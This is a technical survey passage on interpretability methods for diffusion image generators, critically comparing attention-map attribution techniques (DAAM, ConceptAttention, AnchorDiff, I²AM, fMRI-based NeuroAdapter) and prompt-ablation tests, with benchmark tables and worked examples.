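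Here $\tilde a_k^{(t,l,h)}$ is the enlarged grid of weights for word $k$ at step $t$, in layer $l$ and head $h$. The sum $D_k$ is a soft heatmap. Keeping only the pixels where $D_k$ is at least a fraction $\tau$ of its highest value turns the heatmap into a yes-or-no mask.

Scaling each word's attention map to its own maximum hides how much attention the word received. With $\tau = 0.4$, if a noun's map peaks at 10, its mask includes pixels with values of at least 4. If a comma's map peaks at 0.5, its mask includes pixels with values of at least 0.2, yet looks just as definite. Tang and colleagues note that one of their maps, for a comma, was weak in absolute terms, which the rescaled heatmap doesn't show.

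The raw sums are more useful than the masks for working out which words produced the hat. One can average each token's unscaled map over the hat region and divide by the number of grids. Because the weights at every position add up to 1, these averages do too, apart from small interpolation errors. Suppose they are 0.60 for the marker that opens the prompt, 0.16 for "hat", 0.12 for "red" and 0.12 for everything else. The marker's score would be typical of an attention sink, a token that receives a disproportionate share of attention. These averages measure each token's share of attention, which can differ from its contribution to the hat.

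DAAM also assumes that an attention weight at one position applies to the same position in the picture. Tang and colleagues justify this by the U-Net's convolutions, which act locally. But Stable Diffusion's U-Net also contains self-attention layers, through which distant positions exchange information. Information that one position takes from the word "red" can therefore end up elsewhere in the picture, and the map does not show this.

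### How well the maps match objects

Tang and colleagues first tested whether the map for a noun covers the right object. They generated 100 pictures with Stable Diffusion 2.0 from captions in COCO, a standard collection of photographs, and another 100 from captions whose nouns they swapped at random. Annotators outlined the object for each countable noun by hand. The score is the mean intersection over union (mIoU), which divides the area that the mask and outline share by the total area they cover together. In the table, "common objects" are the 80 types that COCO labels, and all scores are percentages.

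| Method | Common objects | All nouns | Common objects, swapped captions | All nouns, swapped captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture as the mask | 20.4 | 21.1 | 19.5 | 19.3 |
| STEGO, trained without outlines | 35.8 | 53.6 | 42.9 | 54.5 |
| DAAM, $\tau = 0.4$ | 64.8 | 60.7 | 60.8 | 58.3 |
| Mask2Former, trained on COCO outlines | 84.0 | 32.5 | 80.0 | 36.7 |
| CLIPSeg, trained on outlines with free text | 78.6 | 71.6 | 74.6 | 70.9 |

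These results are good for a method that was not trained to outline objects. DAAM is given the words to look for, an advantage over STEGO that Tang and colleagues acknowledge. Leaving out denoising steps or layers lowered DAAM's score, which supports summing over all of them.

For words that describe things without clear outlines, such as verbs, they asked people to rate the maps. They drew 200 words from each of 14 parts of speech and had three raters grade each map on a five-point scale from "bad" to "excellent". They dropped any word that a rater found too abstract, which left six parts of speech with enough ratings. Adjectives, verbs, nouns and proper nouns averaged close to "good", while numerals and adverbs were closer to "fair".

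Such ratings measure only plausibility. Tang and colleagues concede that different maps could explain the same word, and that a map for "quickly" might also fit "running". A rater who sees a highlighted dog beside the word "dog" can't tell whether the map for "cat" would have highlighted the same dog.

### Syntax, similar nouns and adjectives

Tang and colleagues then used the maps to study the generator, again Stable Diffusion 2.0. They used 1,000 captions as prompts and compared the masks of 8,000 pairs of grammatically linked words. The masks were broad. Even the masks of unrelated words from the same prompt overlapped by 47.5% (mIoU), compared with 66.6% for words that refer to the same thing.

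Some word pairs overlapped unevenly. On average, 76% of an object noun's mask lay inside its verb's mask, but only 46% of the verb's mask lay inside the noun's. This makes sense because an action involves more of the scene than the thing acted on. More surprisingly, an adjective's mask typically spread beyond the thing it described, with about 78% of the noun's mask inside the adjective's and 62% of the adjective's inside the noun's.

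Researchers tested the effect of similarity in meaning by generating 1,000 pictures from prompts that paired two nouns, such as "a giraffe and a zebra" or "a cake and a bus". Both objects appeared in 52% of pictures when the nouns belonged to the same category and in 61% when they didn't. The nouns' masks overlapped by 46.7% on average when the nouns were similar and by 22.9% when they weren't. Both objects appeared in 72–78% of pictures with low overlap, but in only 10–36% of those with high overlap.

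Tang and colleagues interpret the overlap between the two nouns' maps as entanglement, meaning the network mixes up the nouns. The overlap predicts failure well, but it may be a result of the failure rather than its cause. If only a giraffe appears in the image, the map for "zebra" would fall on the giraffe because it is the nearest match.

In the adjective study, Tang and colleagues intervened by changing the prompt. They generated a picture from "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed", then replaced "rusty" with "metallic" or "wooden" while forcing the network to reuse the attention weights from the first run. The shed changed along with the shovel, becoming grey or wooden. In other prompts, "bumpy", "smooth" and "spiky" changed the hill under a ball, and the colour of a car tinted its background. They give a few examples but no count, so it is unclear how often this happens.

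The experiment also shows a limit of DAAM's maps. Because the attention weights were frozen, "rusty" and "wooden" had identical maps, yet the two words produced different sheds. The difference must have come from the value vectors, which DAAM leaves out.

### Choosing among the attention heads

DAAM weights every head equally. Park, Ko and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts*, examined whether different heads handle different concepts. They used the language model GPT-4o to help list 34 visual concepts, such as animals, materials and colours, and ten words for each. They then generated 2,100 unrelated pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.4. At each step and in each of the 128 cross-attention heads, they compared the picture's queries with the keys of 34 words, one drawn from each concept. For each head, they added a point to the concept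 whose word had the highest average weight over the picture.

With one point per head at each step, 2,100 pictures of 50 steps each produced 105,000 points per head. A concept's 128 totals, one per head, are rescaled to form its head relevance vector. ("Relevance" here is a count of matches and is unrelated to LRP.) Counting winners instead of adding up weights prevents heads with large values from dominating. Each concept's pattern also changed little between denoising steps, which justifies using one vector for the whole run.

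To test the vectors, Park and colleagues multiplied the attention weights of the prompt's words by −2, in one head after another. The copper in one picture disappeared after they altered the 11 heads most relevant to materials, but when they started with the least relevant heads, it remained visible until they had altered 71. In Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), a larger model with about 1,300 heads, a sofa disappeared after they altered the 211 most relevant heads or the 711 least relevant. Measurements of how well the pictures matched their prompts followed the same pattern.

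This test is stronger evidence than a heatmap because it changes the computation. But multiplying by −2 reverses a head's contribution and doubles it, so a head that added 1 unit of copper now subtracts 2. The test therefore shows that these heads can remove the copper, but it doesn't measure how much of it they normally supply.

Park and colleagues also used the vectors to correct misinterpreted words. When "lavender" meant the colour, they strengthened the word's attention in colour heads and reduced it in plant heads. In a human evaluation of ten pictures for each of ten ambiguous prompts, the misinterpretation rate fell from 63.0% to 15.9%.

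A follow-up applied the vectors to DAAM. Park, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation*, averaged only the 30 heads most relevant to animals. They generated 100 pictures from prompts like "photo of a monkey" with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and compared the masks with outlines from Grounded-SAM, an automatic segmentation system. The scores are again mIoU in per cent:

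| Heads used | $\tau = 0.3$ | $\tau = 0.4$ | $\tau = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 128 (DAAM) | 74.9 | 75.4 | 62.6 |
| 20 most relevant | 74.4 | 70.0 | 53.9 |
| 30 most relevant | 77.0 | 77.7 | 67.9 |
| 40 most relevant | 76.7 | 74.1 | 63.2 |
| 30 least relevant | 66.5 | 61.7 | 46.5 |

With 30 heads, the gain over DAAM is about 2 points at DAAM's best threshold. The gain depends on the number of heads: 20 heads did worse than DAAM at every threshold, and 40 did worse at a threshold of 0.4. Park and colleagues chose 30 by testing on the same 100 pictures, so the gain on new pictures may be smaller. Even the least relevant heads reached 66.5%, since almost any head will roughly locate the animal when the picture has one animal and the prompt has one noun.

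Head selection looks more useful when a word has two meanings, though the evidence so far is a single example. For the prompt "A mouse and other office objects are on the desk", the generator drew both a rodent and a computer mouse. The map for "mouse" from the animal heads highlighted only the rodent, the map from the electronics heads highlighted only the computer mouse, and DAAM's map covered both. Someone who marks the computer mouse can see that "mouse" reached it through heads associated with electronics.

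### Concept tokens in diffusion transformers

In a U-Net, the prompt's token vectors stay the same throughout a step, so a researcher can compute a key for a word that isn't in the prompt and compare it with the picture's queries. With joint attention, the text tokens change from block to block, so the new word would have to pass through the same blocks, but adding it to the prompt would alter the picture.

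Helbling, Meral and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptAttention*, solved this by adding tokens for concepts that the user lists, such as "dragon" and "sky". Each concept passes through the text encoder and then through the transformer's blocks, using the network's existing weights for text. Concept tokens attend to the picture patches and to one another, but neither the patches nor the prompt's tokens attend to them, so adding them doesn't change the picture.

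The map then comes from the attention outputs, the weighted sums of value vectors that each token receives. With $o_i$ for the output at patch $i$ and $o_c$ for the output of concept $c$, the score is

$$s_{ic} = \frac{\exp(o_i \cdot o_c)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(o_i \cdot o_{c'})}$$

where the sum runs over all the listed concepts. Helbling and colleagues average the scores over the last 10 of FLUX's 18 blocks that keep separate streams for text and picture.

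They tested the maps on ImageNet-Segmentation, a set of 4,276 photographs with outlined objects. They encoded each photograph as a latent, added noise to about the halfway point, and ran the network on the result. Maps from the attention outputs scored an mIoU of 71.0%, against 59.9% for attention weights and 29.7% for value vectors. The outputs probably work well because a patch on a dog and the concept "dog" both gather information from the dog's other patches, so their vectors end up similar. The score dropped to 62.0% when the concepts could not attend to one another.

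ConceptAttention's advantage was greater in photographs with several kinds of object. On such photographs from Pascal VOC, another standard collection, it scored 51.4%, compared with 27.0% for attention weights from FLUX and 11.0% for DAAM.

Helbling and colleagues' comparison also includes LRP, applied to CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text. It scored 32.9% on ImageNet-Segmentation, or 57.9% when restricted to the last layer. These scores are weak evidence of LRP's quality as an attribution method. If a network recognises a dog from its head alone, a faithful explanation would leave out the body and score poorly against an outline of the whole animal.

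Under this formula, every map depends on the full list of concepts. If a patch has a dot product of 2 with "dog" and 0 with "grass", its score for "dog" is 0.88. Adding "wolf" to the list, with a dot product of 1.8, lowers that score to 0.51, even if the picture and the vector for "dog" stay the same. In practice the vectors also shift, because the concepts attend to one another.

Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, measured this dependence on FLUX by adding concepts to the list. On Pascal VOC photographs with a single target, ConceptAttention scored 64.5%. Their method computes a map for each of many subsets of the list and averages the maps with the Shapley value, which raised the score to 76.8%. For several targets at once, the score rose from 47.6% to 55.3%. The averaging reuses stored vectors, so the generator still runs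 only once.

### Growing a mask from one point

Averaging doesn't fully separate objects that look alike. In a picture of a lion and a tiger, the map for "lion" tends to highlight both animals. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *AnchorDiff*, call this concept leakage and avoid it by taking as little as possible from the concept's map.

Zhang and Zhang's method starts with concept tokens like those of Helbling and colleagues, but keeps only the patch the concept attends to most, called the anchor. It then links patches that seem to belong to the same object. Two patches are linked only if they have similar attention outputs and also distribute their attention over the rest of the picture similarly, with the top 2% of pairs allowed. The second condition is needed because attention outputs were on average 79% similar for two patches on one object and still 67% similar for patches on two lookalikes.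 Finally, the method places a value of 1 on the anchor, lets it spread along the links for 160 rounds, and thresholds the result.

AnchorDiff was tested on 1,272 pictures with two or three similar objects each, some generated and some from the web. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, the anchor fell on the right object 90% of the time. Leakage, the share of a map's total over the outlined objects that fell on the wrong ones, was 44.1% for DAAM with Stable Diffusion 2, 26.4% for ConceptAttention and 12.2% for AnchorDiff. DAAM's score is barely better than the 50% expected from a map that can't distinguish two objects of equal size.

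Zhang and Zhang also repeated the standard tests on single objects. The table compares their mIoU scores with those that Helbling and colleagues had published a year earlier:

| Method | ImageNet, 2025 paper | Pascal VOC, 2025 paper | ImageNet, 2026 paper | Pascal VOC, 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAAM, Stable Diffusion 2 | 47.6 | 45.0 | 72.1 | 63.3 |
| DAAM, SDXL | 64.6 | 56.0 | 70.0 | 58.2 |
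| ConceptAttention, FLUX | 71.0 | 76.5 | – | – |
| ConceptAttention, Stable Diffusion 3.5 | – | – | 72.0 | 71.6 |
| AnchorDiff, Stable Diffusion 3.5 | – | – | 77.3 | 81.5 |

AnchorDiff leads in its own paper. But DAAM's score with Stable Diffusion 2 on ImageNet differs by 24.5 points between the two papers, far more than the gap between most methods. In the newer figures, DAAM and ConceptAttention are level on ImageNet, and ConceptAttention leads only on Pascal VOC. Choices such as the threshold, the amount of added noise and the wording of the class names can affect these scores, so small differences between papers mean little.

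### Locating a concept and causing a region

The maps in this family measure different things, and none of them measures how much a word contributed to a region:

| Map | What a high value at a patch means |
|---|---|
| DAAM | The patch assigned the word a large share of its attention |
| Selective aggregation | The same, counting only the heads relevant to one concept |
| Attention weights from FLUX, as tested above | The word assigned the patch a large share of its attention |
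| ConceptAttention | The patch and the concept gathered similar information, compared with the other listed concepts |
| AnchorDiff | The patch seems to belong to the same object as the anchor |

The FLUX weights describe what the word's vector takes from the picture, but attribution requires knowing what the picture took from the word.

In ConceptAttention, no image patch attends to the concept token, so deleting the token wouldn't change a single pixel of the picture, however sharp its map is. The benchmarks use photographs, which were not generated from a prompt. A high score therefore shows that the network's activations contain information about where the dog is, but not that the word "dog" put it there.

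OVAM, a relative of DAAM, makes maps for words outside the prompt. It converts the new word into keys and compares them with the picture's queries from the original run. The word's value vectors were not used in that run, so the word had no influence on the picture. *BiasMap* (2025), which uses OVAM to study social bias in generated pictures, nevertheless describes the map as the word's spatial influence. If the prompt asks for a nurse and the map for "woman" covers the figure, the map shows where the picture matches "woman". "Nurse", another word in the prompt or the starting noise could have caused the match.

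A word that is in the prompt can influence the picture, but its map still mixes that influence with the location of the matching object. Once the outline of a hat has formed, the patches there produce queries that match "hat", regardless of what caused the outline to form. In *Disentangling Hallucinations*, Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026) tested how much DAAM's maps depend on the word. They encoded photographs from ImageNet-Segmentation, added a little noise, and collected the maps from one denoising step of Stable Diffusion 2. The masks had an mIoU of 65.7% for the correct class and 59.5% for a random class absent from the photograph. Most of the match between mask and object therefore didn't depend on having the right word.

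Bilgiç and colleagues explain this by the similarity of the words' vectors. Across all pairs of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, the average cosine similarity between text vectors was 0.59 and the lowest was 0.10. If a map depends linearly on the text vector and "sheep" has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with "dog", the map for "sheep" contains 0.6 times the map for "dog", plus a remainder. Measuring the map against its own maximum hides the factor of 0.6. Vector similarity can't be the whole explanation, because DAAM's softmax makes it nonlinear and the correlation between word similarity and stray activation was only 0.29. Removing the components that a word's key shares with related words widened the gap between correct and absent classes only from 6.2 to 7.3 points.

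Tracking the maps over time doesn't separate influence from location either. Xiao and Legrady (2026), in *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models*, recorded DAAM maps at each of 30 steps for 60 prompts, using 16 starting noises per prompt. In their examples, attention was spread out and shifted a good deal in the early steps, then settled on the objects. This would happen whether the words determined where the objects went or attention followed the objects as they formed. Xiao and Legrady warn that users may take such maps as proof of cause.

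One way around the problem is to change the prompt during generation and check whether the concept appears. *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions* (2025) does this with SDXL and uses attention maps only as a visual supplement. The maps were often clearer when the prompt was changed at a step where the change usually succeeded. But success means that the object is in the picture, so one would expect a clearer map even if the map showed only where the object is.

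Locating a concept is still useful for attribution because it can supply the region mask. Suppose the prompt "a woman at the races" produces a woman in a hat. A map for "hat" can outline the hat, and relevance propagation can then divide the target score for that region among "woman", "races" and the starting noise. AnchorDiff would suit this task because it usually keeps the mask to one object. But if two women wore hats on opposite sides of the picture, it would probably find only one hat, since it starts from a single anchor.

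## Mapping reference images and brain recordings to image regions

A map for the word "hat" can only cover the generated picture, but a reference image has its own layout, so a map can cover it too. Someone who supplies a photograph of a striped shirt and asks for a picture of a person wearing it may want to know which areas of the new picture the photograph influenced, or which part of the photograph influenced the left sleeve. *I²AM* (Park and Jang, 2024) uses attention maps to address both questions.

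### Attention in two directions

I²AM works on generators that receive the reference image through cross-attention. An encoder usually turns the reference into one vector per patch, and these vectors supply the keys and values, as a prompt's tokens do. Averaging the attention weights over all generated positions gives a map of how much attention each reference patch received.

The same weights add up to 1 at every generated position, so they can't show which parts of the generated picture drew most on the reference as a whole. DAAM avoids this problem by mapping one word at a time. Park and Jang instead recompute the weights by applying the softmax over the generated positions for each reference patch, and then average the results over the reference patches.

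The generator never uses these reversed weights, and they can differ sharply from the ones it does use. Take two generated positions, A and B, and a reference with two patches:

| Position | Query-key products | Weights the generator uses | Reversed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 and 1 | 0.73 and 0.27 | 0.88 and 0.88 |
| B | 0 and −1 | 0.73 and 0.27 | 0.12 and 0.12 |

Positions A and B receive the same mixture of value vectors, but A's score in the reversed map is more than seven times B's. The map shows where the picture matches the reference, which can differ from where the reference contributed most.

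The gap is widest in generators that compress the reference into a single vector. Two of the models Park and Jang studied do this: Paint-by-Example, which fills a masked area with an object from a reference photograph, and DCI-VTON, which dresses a person in a chosen garment. With a single vector, the generator uses the same weights everywhere in the picture. The reversed map still varies across the picture, but these differences don't affect the layer's output.

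Every step, head and layer has its own pair of maps. Adding them all up gives an overall map, and adding up only some gives a separate map for each group of steps, each head or each layer. Park and Jang then scale the result from 0 to 1 and set values of 0.4 or less to zero.

Park and Jang also make a map for a chosen patch of the generated picture by summing that patch's ordinary attention weights over the reference in one layer, across steps and heads. This preserves details that the overall map of the reference loses. Suppose 4 of 100 generated patches show a shirt's logo and put 90% of their attention on the logo in the reference, while the other 96 put 1% there. Averaged over all 100 patches, the logo gets less than 5% of the attention. In one of their examples, the overall map seemed to miss a logo, but the maps for patches on the generated logo highlighted the right place on the garment.

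The patch map would be the easiest to extend to a region mask, by averaging it over the patches inside the mask. It uses the generator's real weights, so it shows which parts of the reference the region attended to, though it still leaves out the value vectors.

### Inpainting, super-resolution and object detection

Park and Jang's inpainting tests mostly concern virtual try-on, in which the generator fills in a person's clothing from a photograph of a garment. StableVITON, a try-on model that keeps a vector for every patch, attended to mostly the same parts of the garment throughout denoising, and many of its heads focused on logos. Its attention varied more between layers, moving from basic colour to details such as logos and buttons. Some heads in the try-on models also attended to areas outside the mask, which Park and Jang consider useful for fitting the garment to its surroundings.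 These observations come from individual pictures, so they do not establish how often the patterns occur.

The super-resolution model studied was PASD, which sharpens a low-resolution image. In layers 2 to 7, a generated patch attended to the same place in the low-resolution image, as it should for the model to add detail without moving anything. In layers 9 and 11, the attention was slightly misaligned.

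PASD's early layers attended little to coarse features. Park and Jang attribute this to the sampler, which mixes the low-resolution image into the starting noise, so the coarse features are there from the beginning. The reference therefore reaches the picture through both the starting noise and attention, and the attention maps cover only the second route. A method that follows gradients back to the input pixels, as local attribution maps do, could cover both.

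The remaining test was object detection. Park and Jang generated pictures with Paint-by-Example and measured how well the map over each picture overlapped with the object (mIoU):

| Method | Overlap |
|---|---|
| MaskFormer, trained on these object types | 29.3% |
| I²AM | 24.2% |
| Random boxes covering 10–30% of the picture | 20.3% |
| YOLOv3, trained on these object types | 19.8% |
| Whole picture | 18.1% |

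I²AM scores only about 4 points higher than random boxes. The I²AM paper presents this result as competitive because it beats YOLOv3, but random boxes beat YOLOv3 too, so the comparison is weak evidence. Paint-by-Example is also one of the single-vector models, so even a perfect score would show only that the map can locate the object.

### A consistency score for inpainting

An inpainting mask marks where the reference ought to have an effect. The Inpainting Mask Attention Consistency Score (IMACS) checks a map against it:

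$$\mathrm{IMACS} = \bar M_{\text{in}} - \lambda\,\bar M_{\text{out}}$$

Here $\bar M_{\text{in}}$ and $\bar M_{\text{out}}$ are the map's mean values inside and outside the mask, and $\lambda$ is a penalty, normally 3. A map that averages 0.5 inside and 0.1 outside scores $0.5 - 3 \times 0.1 = 0.2$. The generated picture's mask is the area to be filled, and the reference's mask is the outline of the garment.

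Park and Jang compared four try-on models, including two versions of their own. Lower scores are better on both FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images, and LPIPS, which measures how visibly a generated image differs from a real photograph of the person in the garment.

| Model | IMACS, generated picture | IMACS, reference | FID | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StableVITON | 0.308 | 0.339 | 10.68 | 0.082 |
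| Custom model, refined | 0.222 | 0.095 | 11.54 | 0.096 |
| Custom model | 0.083 | 0.040 | 11.66 | 0.102 |
| DCI-VTON | 0.079 | – | 13.10 | 0.082 |

They conclude that a higher IMACS correlates with better pictures. FID ranks the models in the same order, but DCI-VTON and StableVITON have almost the same LPIPS score, and four models are too few to establish a correlation. The IMACS ranking also depends on the penalty. Setting $\lambda = 1$ reverses the order of the bottom two models, with DCI-VTON scoring 0.43 and the unrefined custom model 0.24.

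The published scores for other penalties don't fit the definition either. On fixed maps, each increase of 1 in $\lambda$ should lower the score by the same amount. StableVITON's score falls by 0.12 per unit between $\lambda = 3$ and $\lambda = 5$, but by only 0.04 per unit between $\lambda = 5$ and $\lambda = 10$.

DCI-VTON's low score is also hard to interpret because the model uses a single reference vector, so its real attention weights can't scatter. The wrong colours and lost details that Park and Jang blame on scattered attention must therefore have another cause.

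### Finding a fault in a model

The custom model is better evidence that the maps are useful. Park and Jang replaced the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with an image encoder that keeps every patch, then trained the model on images of people paired with garments. The model sometimes confused colours. The patch maps for layer 2 may explain this. Neighbouring patches of the generated shirt should attend to neighbouring parts of the garment, but their attention was scattered and out of order.

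Three terms added to the training objective use the centre of each patch's attention, which is the average position it attends to in the reference. One term penalises centres in the wrong order. If a patch's attention is centred on column 12 of the garment and that of the patch to its right is centred on column 9, the penalty is 3. The other terms keep the centres evenly spaced and concentrate each patch's attention around its centre.

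The refined model corrected the colour error in the paper's example, and LPIPS improved from 0.102 to 0.096. IMACS rose much more, but the new terms act directly on attention within the clothing area, so part of that rise follows directly from adding them. The better pictures are stronger evidence because none of the new terms refers to colour. They suggest that the misaligned attention was a real fault in this model and not just an odd-looking map.

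I²AM works only on image-to-image generators that read the reference through cross-attention. It can't be used on Palette, for example, which receives its reference as extra channels and has no cross-attention. Park and Jang had also hoped to test I²AM on colourisation, depth estimation and style transfer, but found too few models that read a reference through cross-attention.

### Brain areas as inputs

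Some generators try to reconstruct what a person saw from functional MRI (fMRI) recordings, which track brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Many first convert the whole recording into an image or text embedding, which obscures what each brain area contributed. *Towards Interpretable Visual Decoding with Attention to Brain Representations* describes NeuroAdapter, which skips this step. It divides the cortex into 1,000 parcels, keeps the 200 with the clearest signal, and converts each into one token for Stable Diffusion's cross-attention, leaving the text prompt empty.

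A separate linear conversion turns each parcel into a token, so no token contains measurements from another parcel. Each token's score therefore applies to a known place in the brain, without the mixing that a text encoder introduces. Activity in different areas is still correlated, so two parcels can carry much the same information.

To map a group of parcels $\mathcal{R}$, such as those that respond to faces, the developers average its attention weights in each layer:

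$$m_{\mathcal{R}}(i) = \frac{1}{H\,|\mathcal{R}|}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{j\in\mathcal{R}} a_{ij}^{(h)}$$

where $i$ is a picture position, $H$ is the number of heads and $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of parcels in the group. They enlarge each layer's map to the size of the picture, scale it to sum to 1, and average over the layers. The scaling removes the total amount of attention, so a separate calculation gives each parcel's share at every step.

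In the published examples, the maps are spread out in the early steps, when the picture is mostly noise. As shapes form, the map for face areas settles on faces, and the maps for body, scene and word areas settle on matching content. As with prompt words, this sharpening doesn't show whether the brain areas influenced where the objects formed.

The developers averaged the maps over the steps and compared them with outlines from SAM 3, an automatic segmentation system. The baseline is a mask of the whole picture. Its overlap (IoU) with an object's outline equals the share of the picture that the object fills.

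| Brain areas | Pictures | Whole picture | Attention map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 38 | 12.4% | 32.2% |
| Body | 195 | 17.1% | 36.2% |
| Scene | 27 | 60.5% | 19.8% |
| Word | 7 | 19.9% | 45.3% |

Three of the four maps beat the baseline, although the result for word areas rests on only seven pictures. The developers attribute the poor scene result to the outlines, which often cover most of the background, while the map marks informative parts of it. This is possible, since a map that covers 12% of the picture and lies entirely inside a scene filling 60% would score 20%. But a larger map that lies partly outside the scene could get the same score.

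*Prototypes of the Mind* (2026) uses a model that works in the opposite direction, predicting brain activity from pictures. The model also links face and body areas to faces and bodies, but it links a scene area to broad patterns such as the layout of a room. That fits poorly with the idea that scene areas pick out only small parts of the background.

The whole picture is an easy baseline to beat when the object is small. A harder test would compare the map for the brain's face areas with the map for other areas, such as word areas, on the same face. DAAM's maps did well on objects even with the wrong word, and the overlap scores don't rule out a similar effect here.

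### Masking brain areas

A decoder can produce plausible results without relying much on the brain recording. In *MoRE-Brain*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave random brain data to another decoder, MindEye2, and its predicted image embeddings still had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the correct ones. An attribution map that neatly covers a face therefore doesn't prove that the face came from the recording.

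The NeuroAdapter paper tests this by masking groups of parcels in one person's recordings. The network was trained with random parcels missing, so the masked recordings partly resembled its training data. Content accuracy is how often the reconstruction matches the right photograph rather than another one, judged by CLIP features. Detail accuracy uses the same test with features from an early layer of AlexNet, an image classifier. Guessing gives 50% on both.

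| Parcels masked | Content accuracy | Detail accuracy | Pixel correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% | 86.2% | 0.133 |
| 50 in early visual areas | 74.2% | 66.1% | 0.119 |
| 53 in face, body, scene and word areas | 50.4% | 55.4% | 0.019 |

Without the face, body, scene and word areas, the pictures matched the right photograph no better than chance. The two groups of parcels are almost the same size, so the number of missing parcels doesn't explain the difference. The developers also say masking early visual areas leaves the pictures' content intact, which is too strong given a fall of 18 points.

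In NeuroAdapter, removing early visual areas harmed detail less than removing the other group did, even though neuroscientists associate early areas with edges and local layout. This result describes the decoder, not the brain. In *Hi-DREAM*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built a decoder with separate inputs for early, middle and late visual areas, and it reached 92.1% on the content test with early areas alone. Early areas can evidently provide much information about content to a decoder designed to use them.

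The masking experiment shows that the recording matters, but it doesn't confirm the maps, because it removes four kinds of brain area at once and scores the whole picture. To check the face map, one would mask only the face parcels and see whether the picture changes mainly in the face.

High attention to an input is a poor guide to how much masking that input would change the output. The decoder in *Meta-learning In-Context Enables Training-Free Cross Subject Brain Decoding* (2026) assigns more attention to face and body areas when the person saw a face, and more to scene areas when the person saw a place. Yet masking the matching areas barely reduced its accuracy for most categories, probably because other areas carry similar information.

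Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NEURONS++*, did the reverse by amplifying chosen brain areas. When they set the face areas to a fixed high value and cut everything else to a tenth, a classifier's score for faces in the reconstructions rose from 0.67 to nearly 1.00. Amplifying scene areas instead raised the score for places from 0.26 to 0.40 and lowered the score for faces. Such an extreme change shows which way an area pushes the picture, but not how much it contributes to a normal reconstruction.

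### Why named inputs help

Readers can interpret a score for a patch of a reference image by looking at the patch. They can interpret a score for a brain area, such as a face area, because neuroscientists have worked out what it responds to in experiments separate from the generator. If a map attributed a tree in the generated picture to face areas, the result would need explaining. Readers couldn't tell whether a high score for dimension 412 of an embedding was equally odd, because nobody knows what that dimension should do.

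Wang and colleagues' results show that real brain areas are also better units than arbitrary groups. They removed one area at a time and compared the effect on the predicted embedding with how active each area had been. The correlation was 0.36 higher when the activity came from the same recording than when it came from another. When they shuffled the same measurements into random groups of the same sizes 1,000 times, the average gap was only 0.06. Random groups average away the differences between areas, so their scores depend much less on what the person saw.

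Wei and colleagues let their decoder form its own groups, which numbered 16 in the end, and then had to work out what each one did. One group contributed most to outdoor scenes, while others contributed to many kinds of picture and had no obvious label. Labels found this way describe how the decoder behaved on the test pictures, so they can't serve as an independent check on it.

NeuroAdapter's developers labelled a brain parcel only if more than half of it overlapped with a known area. In the person whose recordings they masked, 97 of the 200 parcels had no label, so a large score for one of those would identify a location in the brain but not a known function.

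## Measuring influence by withholding inputs

Masking brain areas showed that a decoder depended on the brain recording, which its attention maps couldn't establish. The same approach works for prompts. To test whether the word "red" influenced a hat in the picture, a researcher can generate the picture again without the word and see what changes.

### Removing a word and keeping the seed

Both runs should use the same random seed, which fixes the starting noise and any noise added during sampling. With $x$ for the original picture, $x'$ for the new one and $m_p$ for the mask weight at pixel $p$, the average change inside and outside the region is

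$$D_{\text{in}} = \frac{\sum_p m_p\,|x_p - x'_p|}{\sum_p m_p}, \qquad D_{\text{out}} = \frac{\sum_p (1-m_p)\,|x_p - x'_p|}{\sum_p (1-m_p)}$$

Suppose removing "red" changes the picture by 0.20 inside the hat and 0.02 outside it, so the word's effect is mostly confined to the hat. If removing "a" produces changes of 0.18 and 0.17, the whole picture has changed, and the 0.18 isn't evidence that "a" affects the hat in particular.

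Small edits often have this second kind of effect. *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022) reports that editing the prompt while keeping the seed produces a completely different image with a different composition, and Tang and colleagues had the same problem in their pilot experiments. Each step's output is the next step's input, so a small difference at the start can grow until the mask that covered a hat in the original picture covers a wall in the new one. *Manipulating Embeddings of Stable Diffusion Prompts* (2023) reports that small changes to the prompt's vectors lead to small changes in the picture. But deleting a word is a large change, because it moves every later token to a new position and alters its vector.

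It also matters whether one removes the word before or after the text encoder. In Stable Diffusion's CLIP encoder, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, as *STEDiff* (2026) explains, so deleting "red" from the text changes the vector for "hat" too. Blanking only the vector for "red" after encoding leaves "hat" as it was, possibly with enough about the colour to keep the hat red. (*Follow the Flow* (2025) turns this around and replaces the other tokens' vectors with padding, to find out what one token carries alone.)

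With closed generators, users can change only the text. *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits* (2026) edits prompts for GPT-Image one concept at a time and checks how well the new pictures match the original prompt. Removing the object of a verb lowers the match, while rewording an existing detail makes little difference. Because this method compares meaning, the two pictures don't have to line up, but the score applies to the whole picture rather than to a region such as the hat. Image editing is more stable because the input photograph can stay the same. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026) does this while varying the words of the editing instruction, which should keep much of the layout in place.

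### Comparing predictions at a fixed latent

The layout can't drift if both prompts are applied to the same latent. One takes a noisy latent $x_t$, runs the network once with the full prompt $c$ and once with the edited prompt $c'$, and subtracts:

$$d_t = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c')$$

Large differences mark the cells where the edit matters at that step. DiffEdit, an early editing method described in *InstructEdit* (2023), thresholds these differences to decide which part of a photograph to repaint. A map from a single noise draw is unstable, so *Optimisation-Based Multi-Modal Semantic Image Editing* (2023) averages over several seeds.

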